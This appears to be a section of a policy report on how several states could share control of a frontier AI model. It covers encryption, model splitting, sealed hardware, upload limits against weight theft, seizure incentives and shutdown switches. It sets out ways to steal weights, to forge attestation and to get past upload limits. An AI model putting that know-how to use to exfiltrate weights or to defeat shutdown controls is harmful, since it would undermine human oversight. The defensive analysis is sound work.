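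Most of a language model's computation is multiplication and addition. The other operations, such as comparing two numbers, need more elaborate protocols and now cause most of the delay. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up these operations for a pair of servers. It assumes that the servers do not collude and that both follow the protocol, even if one tries to learn from what it sees. It also relies on a dealer to prepare the random numbers. In a joint project the dealer would be a weak point, because it knows a and would learn the weight if it saw w − a. The members could generate the random numbers jointly instead, with extra computation and communication. With more than two parties, the weights stay hidden as long as one of them refuses to pool its shares.

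On smaller language models, the system built by Ma and colleagues ran 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than Sigma, the best earlier system of this type. Sigma's developers had reported that one pass through a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights took roughly 40 seconds. The new system might need about half a minute if the gain holds at that size. Other systems are much slower. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier measurements of five to eight minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model with 7 billion weights. At five minutes per token, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours.

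### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers it cannot read. In a simplified version of a scheme Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010, the secret key might be 1,009. To encrypt a number below 20, the key holder adds a small multiple of 20, called noise, and a random multiple of 1,009. The number 5 could become 5 + 20 + 7 × 1,009 = 7,088, and 3 could become 3 + 20 + 4 × 1,009 = 4,059.

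The computer multiplies these and gets 28,770,192. The key holder divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 575, then divides that by 20 and keeps the remainder, 15, which is the right answer. But the noise has grown from 20 to 560. After one more multiplication by the encrypted 3, the noise would exceed the key, and decryption would give a wrong number. Real schemes have far more room for noise, but running a language model uses it up many times over, so the computer has to refresh the encrypted numbers regularly. This step, called bootstrapping, takes a lot of computation.

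The members could encrypt the weights with a public key and split the matching private key among themselves. A data centre could then run the model without being able to read the weights. A quorum of members would decrypt each answer, but a quorum that colluded could also decrypt the weights. The members would also need proof that they were decrypting a genuine answer, because a dishonest host could slip a few encrypted weights into each answer.

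The fastest published systems solve a different problem, because they encrypt only the user's text and let the server read the weights. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) describes this usual set-up. The best result of this kind is in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose system processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in 21.6 seconds on eight Nvidia workstation chips, 25.3 seconds on eight H100s and 94.5 seconds on one H100. By rough calculation, a single H100 needs about a hundredth of a second without encryption, so encryption makes it around ten thousand times slower.

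These times cover only reading the prompt. *MOAI* (2026) reports about 24 seconds of chip time per layer for a single token in the same model, which would be about 13 minutes over all 32 layers. Comparisons between systems are also rough. *Cachemir* (2026), for example, calculates its competitors' times from the number of operations they should need. But progress is fast. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) reports a 4.5-fold speed-up over an earlier method on one H100, which cuts the time for a 128-token input to about six minutes. The method from You and colleagues is roughly four times faster still.

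Encrypting the weights as well would take more computation. Multiplying encrypted data by readable weights takes about three-quarters of the time in the *MOAI* breakdown. If the weights were encrypted, nearly all of these multiplications would be between two encrypted numbers, and each would need an additional slow step called key switching. The encrypted weights would also take up far more memory. None of the timings above covers this case, and a frontier model may have a hundred times as many weights as Llama-3-8B.

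Older estimates of these overheads still circulate. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) quoted overheads of more than 24 times for multiparty computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. These outdated figures came from work published between 2014 and 2017 and describe single multiplications, so they are of little use for estimating how long a whole language model takes to run today.

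### Splitting the model into parts

These overheads led Martic and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, to propose model splitting. They describe two parties, Alice and Bob. Alice holds the model's first layer, meaning the first stage of its calculation, and Bob holds the others. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Alice runs the data through her layer.
2. She sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to Bob.
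3. Bob completes the calculation and measures the error. He then works backwards through his layers to find out how each weight contributed to it.
4. He sends Alice the gradients, which tell her how changes in her activations would affect the error.
5. Alice uses them to work backwards through her own layer, and both can then adjust their weights.

Inference needs only the forward pass, in which Bob finishes the calculation and produces the answer. Either party can stop the model by refusing to take part. The calculation runs at nearly normal speed because each party works with ordinary, readable numbers.

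The weakness is that Bob might train a replacement for Alice's layer. To measure how hard this is, Martic and colleagues assume a thief who has all the training data and every weight except the missing ones. They then compare the thief's costs with those of the original training. Let C(α) be the number of steps in which the original training covered a fraction α of the way from an untrained model to its best performance. Let C′(α) be the number of steps that the thief needs to reach the same level. Then

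hardness(α) = the lowest expected value of C′(α) / C(α) that any retraining method can achieve.

Hardness ranges from 0, when the thief needs no further training to complete the model, to 1, when completing it takes as much training as starting from scratch. For example, if an untrained image classifier is always wrong and the trained one is wrong 40 percent of the time, then 80 percent of the progress means an error rate of 52 percent. If the original training took 10,000 steps to reach that rate and the thief takes 1,700, the hardness is 17 percent.

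The researchers trained several networks, replaced one part of each with random numbers and retrained them. AlexNet and ResNet50 classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The other three systems learned by trial and error, two on Atari video games and one on the three-dimensional levels of DeepMind Lab. The table gives the median amount of retraining needed with the most efficient method tried, and the ranges show how that amount varied with the part replaced.

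| Model | Cost of full recovery | Cost of recovering 80% of the progress |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C (Atari) | 11–66% | 5–57% |
| Rainbow (Atari), old game records deleted | 70–71% | 59–66% |
| Rainbow (Atari), old game records kept | 39–52% | 26–35% |
| IMPALA (DeepMind Lab) | 39–51% | 33–55% (for 90% of the progress) |

Full recovery took around 40 percent of the original training in many settings, while partial recovery often took much less, especially for the image models. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, and 40 percent of that would be about $2.6 billion. A large state could afford that, or it might settle for a slightly worse model for much less.

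The number of missing weights made little difference. AlexNet's smallest layer has about 35,000 weights and its largest about 16.8 million, yet the figures for replacing them were 39 and 41 percent, respectively. If this holds for larger models, a member cannot make its partners much more dependent on it by holding more of the weights.

All these figures are upper bounds, because hardness depends on the best possible method and the researchers tried only four: retraining the whole network, training only the missing part, adding extra layers, and starting from different random numbers. Some figures may also reflect the training schedule more than the missing part. Recovering 90 percent of AlexNet's progress took exactly half as much training as the original, whichever layer was missing. The retraining schedule also first reduced the size of the network's adjustments half as far in, after 30,000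 batches instead of 60,000, so a thief with a faster schedule might have needed less training.

### What language models change

Large language models are probably easier to complete when layers are missing. Like ResNet50, they have skip connections, which carry data past a layer and add it to the layer's output. Each layer therefore only refines what is already there, and the model can sometimes work without it. Andrey Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that some open models lost little on question-answering tests after the researchers removed up to half of the layers and briefly retrained the models. If a member held a few middle layers, its partners might be able to run the model without them.

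The parties also see each other's activations every time they run the model. Martic and colleagues mention using these as a possible attack but did not test it. A language model starts by looking up each token in a table with one row of numbers per token. If that table were Alice's part and Bob could see the text, he would have copied her whole part once every token had come up. For deeper parts, he could train a substitute on recorded inputs and outputs. Access to the full model's answers would also help, since he could use them to guide the retraining through distillation. The Rainbow results support this, since keeping the trained system's game records considerably reduced the training needed for recovery.

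Alice could make this harder by holding several separate parts or by hiding the users' text from Bob. But nobody has published comparable experiments on a frontier language model, so the members would have to test how hard it is on their own model before relying on that difficulty.

### Parts that keep changing

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposes something similar for a much larger group. In protocol learning, participants who may be strangers contribute chips to train a model and receive ownership shares in it. Users then pay to run the model through the network. Long suggests smaller countries could take part and gain a say in the model's design. The business model works only if nobody can obtain the complete weights, so he requires that extracting a usable copy take more computation than training a new model.

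Splitting a model among members does not by itself prevent one party from obtaining all of it, because a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until they had held every part. In a joint project, an intelligence service could do much the same by stealing one member's part this year and another's the next.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) counters this by continually changing the parts, much as the holders of a split key renew their shares. Suppose the first part ends by multiplying by 6 and the second begins by multiplying by 20, so together they multiply by 120. The first holder picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies its 6 by it, while the second divides its 20 by it. They now have 12 and 10, which still multiply to 120. After another change, using 5, they have 60 and 2. A thief who combines the old 12 with the new 2 gets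 24 instead of 120, so the stolen copy doesn't work.

In a real model, thousands of numbers cross each boundary, so the multiplier is a large random matrix T. If the first part ends with a matrix V and the second begins with U, the holders replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, where T⁻¹ undoes T. The product stays the same:

(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

Both holders then delete T. The safest choice for T is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the data without stretching it and so keeps rounding errors small. Because of the skip connections, the weights in each part depend on the changes at both of its boundaries. A thief therefore needs all the parts from within three consecutive changes.

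Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two open language models, one with half a billion weights and one with about a billion. At 32-bit precision, the models predicted text practically as well as before. At the lower precisions common in practice, they eventually became unusable unless the researchers kept a high-precision copy on disk and applied the changes to that copy. Changing the parts every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to the running time and 10 percent to the memory use. During training, making changes every 100 steps added 1.6 percent to the time. The method does not work with Adam, the most common training algorithm, but training with the alternative Muon went as well as it did without the changes.

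To simulate theft, the researchers combined parts of the billion-weight model taken at different times. The result performed about as badly as an untrained model. Repairing it by further training took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train a new model to the same moderate level of performance, and at least 80 percent for a higher level. This result is stronger than Martic's but falls short of Long's own 2024 requirement. The researchers consider even 10 percent out of reach for individual attackers and their coalitions, but a large state could afford that much.

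The 60 percent figure also comes from a model in which every boundary between layers was mismatched. If five countries each held one block of layers, only the four boundaries between blocks could be mismatched, so repair would probably take fewer resources.

A member can also save a copy of its own part after every change. If the model has only two parts, that member needs to steal the other part only once, because it will always have a matching copy of its own. Changing the parts helps only when a thief has to collect them from several members at different times.

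Another attack uses the activations and requires less computation. If the same text passes a boundary at two different times, the two sets of activations differ only by the changes made in between. With enough text, a thief who has both sets can calculate the matrix that connects an old part to a new one, and needs almost no retraining. Long and colleagues consider this impractical in a large network, where the same input is very unlikely to appear twice at the right place. They would catch faked activations by comparing them with those of other participants. This defence looks weak in a project with a handful of members, because any member allowed to use the model can enter the same document twice.

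The method also assumes an honest majority, with each attacker holding only a small fraction of the machines. If the project kept three copies of each part of a nine-part model and reassigned parts at random at every change, as the method's basic calculation assumes, one of nine equal members could collect the whole model within a few hours. A state with half of the machines, like the United States in Forethought's plan, would succeed almost at once. To prevent this, the project would have to give each member a fixed part. The experiments all ran on a single machine and did not cover attacks that infer secrets from timing or other physical traces.

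### Distance, absence and collusion

Members in different countries would have to pass activations over long-distance links. The amount of data is modest for inference. If each token is represented by 16,384 two-byte numbers, about 33 kilobytes per token must pass from one member to the next, and a ten-gigabit link could carry about 38,000 tokens per second. Delay is the bigger problem, because the model has to finish one token before it can start the next. A 20,000-kilometre circuit of optical fibre takes at least a tenth of a second, which limits a single conversation to ten tokens per second. Petals, a volunteer system that splits models over the internet, reaches about six tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model, according to Long. The chips can work on other conversations while they wait.

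Training moves far more data. With 10 million tokens per step, each boundary would carry about 330 gigabytes in each direction. This would take over four minutes on a ten-gigabit link and under three seconds on a terabit link, which states could build or lease. The largest public run of this type that Long and colleagues mention trained a model with 7.5 billion weights in 2025. Distance slows multiparty computation the most because the parties have to exchange messages many times for each token, and two systems listed in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* sent about 60 and 285 gigabytes.

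If each part has only one holder, any member that drops out stops the model for everyone. Members can prevent this by keeping spare copies. With three members and three parts, each part could go to a different pair of them. Any two members could then run the model, while one alone would lack a third of it.

This works less well in larger groups. To copy Forethought's rule that any six of nine founders can open the weights, the project would have to cut the model into 126 parts, one for each possible group of five founders, and give each part to the four founders outside that group. If the parts were equal, each founder would hold 56 of them, or 44 percent of the model. Any five founders together would lack only one part, less than 1 percent of the weights, and could probably replace it or do without it. With Shamir's scheme, five shares of a key reveal nothing about the key. Multiparty computation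 can use the same kind of shares so that five members still learn nothing about the weights from their shares, but it runs at the speeds described above.

Spare copies also make the model harder to stop. Long calls this the "No-Off problem" and considers it the greatest risk of protocol learning. The model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to cover every part, and those who earn money from it have reason to stay. Without spare copies, any member could shut the model down, whether because it was dangerous or because of an ordinary trade dispute.

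Collusion is hard to detect under all three methods. Two members can pool their shares, keys or parts just by copying files, and their partners would see nothing unusual while the model ran. The project can lower the risk by choosing holders with conflicting interests.

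## Data centres on one member's territory: sealed hardware, shutdown rights and seizure

Dividing the weights among the members either makes the model very slow or leaves gaps that a determined state could exploit. The members could instead put the whole model on ordinary AI chips in one data centre and prevent its operators from reading the weights. Chip makers already sell confidential computing for this purpose. It slows the model only slightly, but the members have to trust the hardware, its manufacturer and everyone with physical access to it. It also does not stop the host state from seizing the building.

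### How a sealed machine gets the key

Confidential computing hides a running program from the data centre's operator by having the processor encrypt the program's memory with a key the operator cannot reach. Newer AI chips extend this protection by blocking outside access to their memory and encrypting the data they exchange with the processor and with each other.

NVIDIA has published a reference design for companies that want to run their models on somebody else's computers. NVIDIA considers theft of the weights by the owner of those computers the biggest risk for such a company, and a joint project faces the same risk from its host. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure, which in slightly condensed form goes as follows:

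1. The model's owner builds and signs an image, a file containing all the software that the protected machine will run. It encrypts the weights and writes a policy that lists the acceptable software, hardware and settings. It then gives the key and the policy to a key-management service.
2. The operator sets up the hardware and starts the protected machine from the image.
3. A verifier, which is a program that checks evidence, sends the machine a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
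4. The machine returns signed reports from the processor and the AI chips on their firmware, settings and software, all tied to the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the reports with the policy.
6. If everything matches, the key-management service confirms the machine's identity and sends the key through an encrypted channel into the protected memory.
7. The machine decrypts the weights there and starts to answer questions.

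The nonce prevents the host from installing altered software and then resending reports recorded before the change. The verifier also rejects unknown firmware, disabled security features and certificates that the chip maker has revoked. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must withhold the key if any part of the evidence fails to match, and must keep a record of key releases that contains no weights or prompts.

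### Several owners instead of one

According to NVIDIA, one company controls both the encrypted model and its keys in this design. The key-management service is also on the operator's premises, which would be a poor location if the operator answers to the host government.

A joint project could divide the owner's role among its members. Each member would run its own verifier at home and hold one share of the key. Before starting, a machine would collect a nonce from every member and send them all its evidence, together with a public key newly created in its protected memory. Each member that accepted the evidence would encrypt its share with that public key and send it back. The machine would combine the shares in protected memory, where the operator could not read them. Under Forethought's rule of six founders out of nine, a machine with altered software would have to get past six separate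 checks.

The members would also have to agree on what to approve. The image may contain millions of lines of code, and a member that approves a fingerprint without knowing what code it represents has checked very little. Each member could compile the source code itself and confirm that the fingerprints match. The policy would have to rule out remote logins, unrecorded further training and any function that copies memory out of the system. Changes would need the same quorum as the key, so an urgent security fix could wait for days while six governments examined it.

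Once a machine has the key, the members cannot take it back. They could limit how long the machine keeps it with a lease, under which the approved software deletes the key and the weights unless six founders renew its permission every 24 hours. Any four founders could then stop the model by not renewing, even if the host had cut the cables. But the lease works only if the operator cannot tamper with the machine's clock, and a network failure lasting more than a day would stop the model for everyone.

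The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a small demonstration of this kind of arrangement, using software that the institute, a non-profit working on AI risk, developed with the company Mithril Security. A "custodian" lends a model to a "borrower", who runs it on their own computers but cannot read the weights. The custodian receives reliable figures on how much the borrower computes and has an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The institute suggests that the United States could lease models to its allies in this way. In a joint project, the members together would be the custodian and the host would be the borrower. The demonstration shows that the software can enforce such terms, but not that it can do so against a state. It ran on Intel processors without AI chips, and the developers warned that it was too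 slow and too exposed to some hardware attacks for immediate use.

### The loss of speed

The slowness of the 2023 demonstration is no longer typical. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work run with and without protection on a server with eight B200 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) makes the same comparison on a single chip of the previous generation.

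| Work | Chips | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 229 billion weights | 4 B200 | 1.5% less output |
| Inference, same model | 8 B200 | about 3% less output |
| Inference, same model, short answers | 8 B200 | 14% less output |
| Inference, smaller model, unmodified software | 1 B200 | 35–39% slower |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 11–13% more time per step |
| Training, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 24% more time per step |
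| Inference, 7 billion weights | 1 H100 | 15% less output |
| Inference, 30 billion weights | 1 H100 | 17.5% less output |

Wang and colleagues give the last two gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the lower speed. NVIDIA claims 98 percent of normal performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Asad and Grunseid, of the firm Confidential.ai, come close to that figure only after adjusting the software.

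The adjustments matter because protected mode delays each instruction from the processor to the AI chip, by about 12 microseconds in their measurements. A small test program that sent about 181 instructions for each token ran 2.4 times slower with protection, but only 4 percent slower when it bundled them into a single package. Software cannot remove the delay from encrypting traffic between AI chips, so training slows down more than inference.

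All these results come from single servers. Eight B200s have almost 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a model with one trillion weights fits only if each weight takes up one byte or less. A larger model needs several servers, and protected mode blocks the direct path between the network card and the AI chip, so data must go through the processors instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds. Frontier training runs use thousands of servers, so 11 to 13 percent is probably too low for them.

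### A host with its hands on the machines

Asad and Grunseid measured the protection's overhead but assumed that it works, which is doubtful against a host state. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. Their products should stop a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator, but not an engineer who opens the server. Since 2025, academic researchers with physical access have bypassed the protection of current server processors with fairly cheap equipment, and in some cases they have obtained the secrets used to sign attestation reports.

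A stolen signing secret does more harm than a leak from one machine. After a single successful theft, the host could forge reports for a machine with no protection, and every member's verifier would accept them. Having nine verifiers is no safer than having one, because they all check the same signature.

The members would therefore need people on site. They could station inspectors from other member states in the data centre, seal the racks and put the chips in enclosures that erase the chips' keys when opened. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for the computing cores and memory of AI chips, but they warn that chip makers need years to develop such features.

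Maintenance would make the inspectors' work harder. Meta reported in 2024 that its training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and that hardware caused about 78 percent of the interruptions. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 37 hardware failures a day, many of which would require a technician to open a machine. The members could forbid repairs inside the sealed area and destroy broken servers instead. This would waste hardware but be much easier to supervise.

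The members would also have to trust the chip maker. Each chip signs its reports with a secret set during manufacture, and the maker's certificate confirms that the secret is genuine. NVIDIA and Intel, whose chips both research teams used, are American companies. The US government could order them to certify a fake machine or to sign a firmware update that leaks the key. It could also stop the project's machines in Japan and Germany with a single order to NVIDIA to revoke their certificates, because a verifier that follows NVIDIA's design rejects revoked certificates. The members might agree to ignore a revocation until a quorum had confirmed it, but this would delay their response to a real breach.

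Buying from another maker would not help much, since AMD is also American and Huawei is Chinese. For links between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, one behind the other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The members could similarly fit each server with a second security chip from another member state and require both signatures. This would make false certificates less useful, but it would not reveal a weakness inside the AI chip itself. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other safeguard. The members could X-ray and test sample chips, which might catch crude changes.

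### Limiting what leaves the building

Because the weights are so large, a remote thief cannot copy the model quickly if the cables out of the data centre carry data slowly. This defence does not depend on the chips, and it works even against a thief who completely controls the data centre's computers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the limit holds whatever method of attack the thief uses. At 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) takes just over nine days to send, and a two-terabyte model takes more than eighteen.

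Since May 2025, Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. *Activating ASL3 protections* calls these limits preliminary and describes the company's security measures as aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The company's systems can also block suspicious traffic, and it expects to lower the limits until a thief would find it very hard to send out the weights before anyone noticed. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it still works when monitoring fails.

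The model's answers have to leave through the same cables. Suppose the project serves 100 million people, and each receives 1,000 tokens a day. At 32 bits per token, this takes about 37 megabits per second, or two terabytes every five days. A limit on outgoing data high enough for this traffic would also let a thief who could use all of the capacity take the whole two-terabyte model in five days.

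Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes compressing the answers. A weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, runs both inside and outside the protected area. Both copies predict the next token of each answer, and the strong model sends out only the information needed to correct the prediction. If this reduces each token to a tenth of a bit, which the paper presents as an optimistic case, the answers in the example would take over four years to reach two terabytes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a stricter version in which the strongest model only answers short questions from a weaker one, which writes the text for the user.

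A Redwood Research author estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that the scheme would cheaply prevent theft by anyone who does not get past the data centre's physical security. The estimate rests partly on a guess that a developer's best model will produce about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has weights. The imagined service for 100 million people would produce a trillion tokens in ten days, so a joint project with a large public service would depend heavily on compression. A project that used its best model mainly for research inside the building could prevent theft much more easily.

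Limits on outbound data give little protection against the host, which can lay another cable or carry out a drive. If it has obtained the key, a drive with the encrypted weights is all it needs. The limits also make it harder to spread the project over several countries. When a model is split between distant sites for training, each training step may send about 330 gigabytes across each boundary, as calculated earlier. At 10 megabits per second, one transfer would take three days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules. They mention a speculative alternative in which physical drives carry the updates between sites once a day.

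### When seizure would pay

Seals and inspectors work best against a host that wants to avoid an open break. A host that has stopped caring can send soldiers to the data centre and work on the machines at leisure. Whether this would pay depends on four quantities:

- v is the extra value per year of having the model alone instead of sharing it.
- T is the number of years before others catch up.
- p is the probability that the host ends up with a working model.
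- L is the total value of what the host loses by breaking with its partners, including access to later models.

If the host loses L whether or not the seizure succeeds, then seizure pays when

p × v × T > L

The amounts in the following table are invented and serve only to show how the terms interact.

| Situation | p | v (billion dollars) | T (years) | Expected gain | L | Does seizure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
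| Partners can soon run the model elsewhere | 0.8 | 200 | 1.5 | 240 | 300 | No |
| Partners have no usable copy | 0.8 | 200 | 3 | 480 | 300 | Yes |
| The same, but a shutdown switch usually works | 0.3 | 200 | 3 | 180 | 300 | No |
| The model greatly speeds up AI research | 0.3 | 1,000 | 3 | 900 | 300 | Yes |
| Partners can soon run the model, but the project may collapse anyway | 0.8 | 200 | 1.5 | 240 | 150 | Yes |

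The last case is the same as the first, except that the partnership has an even chance of failing anyway. The host therefore expects to lose half as much by breaking with its partners, which is enough to make seizure worthwhile. A serious quarrel among the members thus raises the risk of seizure, even if no one had planned to cheat.

A model that can do AI research is the hardest case. The host could use it to build a better model, and that one to build the next, which would make the host's lead more valuable and longer-lasting. Forethought expects a project of this kind to matter most at that stage. A safeguard strong enough for an ordinary commercial model may fail at that point.

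Under Forethought's plan, the United States would lose a lot by breaking with its partners, because the other founders include countries that supply essential chip-making equipment. Forethought lists withholding this equipment among the threats that could bring the United States into the project, and the partners could make the same threat later to deter it from seizing the machines. But the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years, and a shortage of new chips in the third year would come too late if a twelve-month lead were decisive.

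The same reasoning favours a small host. A neutral country with few other AI chips could do less with a stolen model than the United States could, and would suffer more from its partners' anger. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested Singapore for the single facility they proposed. But a small state may be unable to resist a larger one that threatens or invades it.

### Spreading the plants: the plans of 1946

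Governments considered the same problem at the start of the nuclear age. In March 1946, advisers led by the American public official David Lilienthal, and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of producing material for bombs. The advisers accepted that no guard force could protect a plant from the government of the country around it, so they proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations. If a state seized those on its territory, other nations would still have comparable ones on theirs, and the seizure would give them an unmistakable warning.

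Spreading the plants reduces T in the condition above. The host can still seize what it has, but the others can quickly match it. Forethought's plan partly follows this idea by placing half of the project's computing capacity outside the United States. But the authority proposed in 1946 would have owned all the dangerous plants, while most American AI chips would remain outside the joint project. According to Abecassis and colleagues, American chips far outnumber those of the other six G7 members combined. After a seizure, Washington could move the model to private American data centres, while its partners would have little beyond their half of the project.

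A state that seized a uranium plant in 1946 would still have had to make the material and build the bombs, which would have given other states time to respond. A state that seized a data centre already running the model could use it without that preparation. Spreading the data centres out would work only if each group of partners had a complete copy of the model and enough chips to run it before the seizure, and every extra site would give thieves another target.

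The American government changed the plan before presenting it. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that violators be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which the parties would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, before settling the details of control.

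The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto. It also argued that an authority with a Western majority would control parts of the Soviet economy, since it would own plants and mines on Soviet soil and decide where to build new ones. It further objected that the authority's inspectors would intrude on Soviet sovereignty. In December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union had been working on its own bomb throughout the talks and tested it in August 1949.

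These objections would apply to a joint AI project with a dominant member. The eight smaller founders in Forethought's plan would be roughly in the position Moscow feared, because the United States would have a majority on ordinary questions. The dispute over timing would also return, because the United States could seize the only working site if the American half of the project opened a year before the rest. The members could avoid this by keeping the final weights out of every data centre until the sites abroad were ready, although an American contractor would find it hard to leave expensive machines idle for so long.

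### Who may switch the machines off

A shutdown switch reduces p, the chance that a seizure produces a working model. Shutdown can mean pausing the model, erasing the key and the readable weights from the machines, or destroying the chips. Forethought would give the leaders of all founding members access to switches for the project's data centres. In a footnote, it credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder variant, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only those. Forethought thinks the United States would find this variant easier to accept.

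How much this variant deters seizure depends on each founder's share of the chips. If shares matched equity, the United States would own 78 percent of the founders' chips (52 of their 67 equity points). If it seized the American sites and the other founders destroyed all their chips there, it would still have 78 percent of the machines at those sites, along with the country's private data centres. If each founder owned one-ninth of the chips instead, the United States would be left with 11 percent, but it would be unlikely to agree to equal shares if it had paid for most of the chips.

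Destroying the chips would also leave the weights intact, and a host with a readable copy could run the model elsewhere. A switch that erases the key and the readable weights would therefore usually be more useful than one that burns out the hardware. Either switch would have to act before the host's engineers had copied the model.

The host controls the power supply and the network, so a command sent from Tokyo or Canberra will not arrive if soldiers have cut the cables first. The lease described earlier can still pause the machines, because they stop when permission fails to arrive. Nobody would want chips to destroy themselves for the same reason, since a broken cable could then cost the project billions of dollars. A switch that destroys chips therefore has to wait for a command, which the host can block.

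False alarms are the main argument against giving every founder a switch for the whole project. Suppose each of the nine has a 2 percent chance per year of pressing it by mistake, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is then 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent a year, and each mistake would destroy everything. In Finnveden's variant, mistakes would be just as frequent, but each would affect only that founder's chips, so the project would lose an average of 2 percent of its chips a year. If three founders had to act together, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would fall to about 0.06 percent a year. The real figure would be higher, because the founders might all believe the same false intelligence report.

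The American order against Mythos in June 2026 shows how hard it could be to judge whether a seizure has begun. In the first few days, nobody in Europe could know whether access would return. If a similar order had applied to a joint project, a founder might reasonably have taken it for the start of a seizure. Destroying the chips in the first week would then have caused a permanent loss over a temporary dispute.

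A member could also use its switch as a threat. If the project ended, a founder with 2 percent of the equity would lose far less of the profits than the United States, with 52 percent, so the smaller founder could credibly demand better terms. A hostile outsider might put pressure on the weakest founder or bribe the official who guards its switch. The United States could press its allies, many of which depend on it for defence, to hand over their switches before a seizure. If any three founders acting together could use the switch, the United States would have to win over or neutralise six of the other eight to disable it.

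Finnveden's variant offers less opportunity for blackmail because each member can threaten only its own property, but it only weakly deters the member most able to seize the project. A better compromise would be to let three founders order a pause or the erasure of the key, and give nobody the power to destroy chips. The members could restore an erased key from their shares, so a mistake would mean a restart, and a blackmailer would have much less to threaten with.

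### Two keys in one building

The remaining difficulty is making sure that the order reaches the machines. The United States and Britain dealt with a similar problem with the sixty American Thor missiles in service in England from 1959 to 1963. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, while American officers kept custody of the nuclear warheads. Both governments had to agree to a launch. At the site, a British officer had a key to launch the missile and an American officer had another to arm the warhead.

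Under the arrangement, each government had its own officer beside the missile, so its veto did not depend on a communications link to its capital. Seizure was still physically possible, because Britain had far more soldiers in the area than the United States did, and a key switch would not have stopped skilled engineers for long. The Americans relied mainly on the alliance to prevent it, since the alliance was worth much more to Britain than a few stolen warheads.

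American politicians were less comfortable with the arrangements elsewhere in Europe. In late 1960, members of the congressional committee on atomic energy visited NATO bases and found a lone American sentry guarding armed allied aircraft. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe. A host country could still have taken a weapon, but the lock would have delayed its use and given Washington time to react.

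For a joint AI project, delay is less useful if the host can eventually break the lock, because it could then copy the model without limit. The officer on site is the more useful part of the Thor arrangement. Teams from several other members could live at each data centre and hold a local switch that erases the key and cuts the power, which also clears the readable weights from memory. The host might arrest them or try to separate them from the switch, but it would have to do so before any of them could react, and erasing a 32-byte key takes less than a second.

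## What equal access would have to mean

Sealed hardware and foreign inspectors make it harder for a host state to take the model. But a host can also leave the model in place and give its partners poor service. A treaty that promised "equal access" would have to define the term, because two members can use the same weights and get very different service. The American order of June 2026 is the best recent example of this, although the account in first-hand sources is more complicated than the usual one.

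### How Europe lost access in June 2026

Anthropic had not yet released Claude Mythos 5 on 2 June, although Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that Europe received it that day and lost it ten days later. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet security requirements. Anthropic had also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two were still discussing secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. An ENISA official confirmed in Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* that the agency could not yet use the model.

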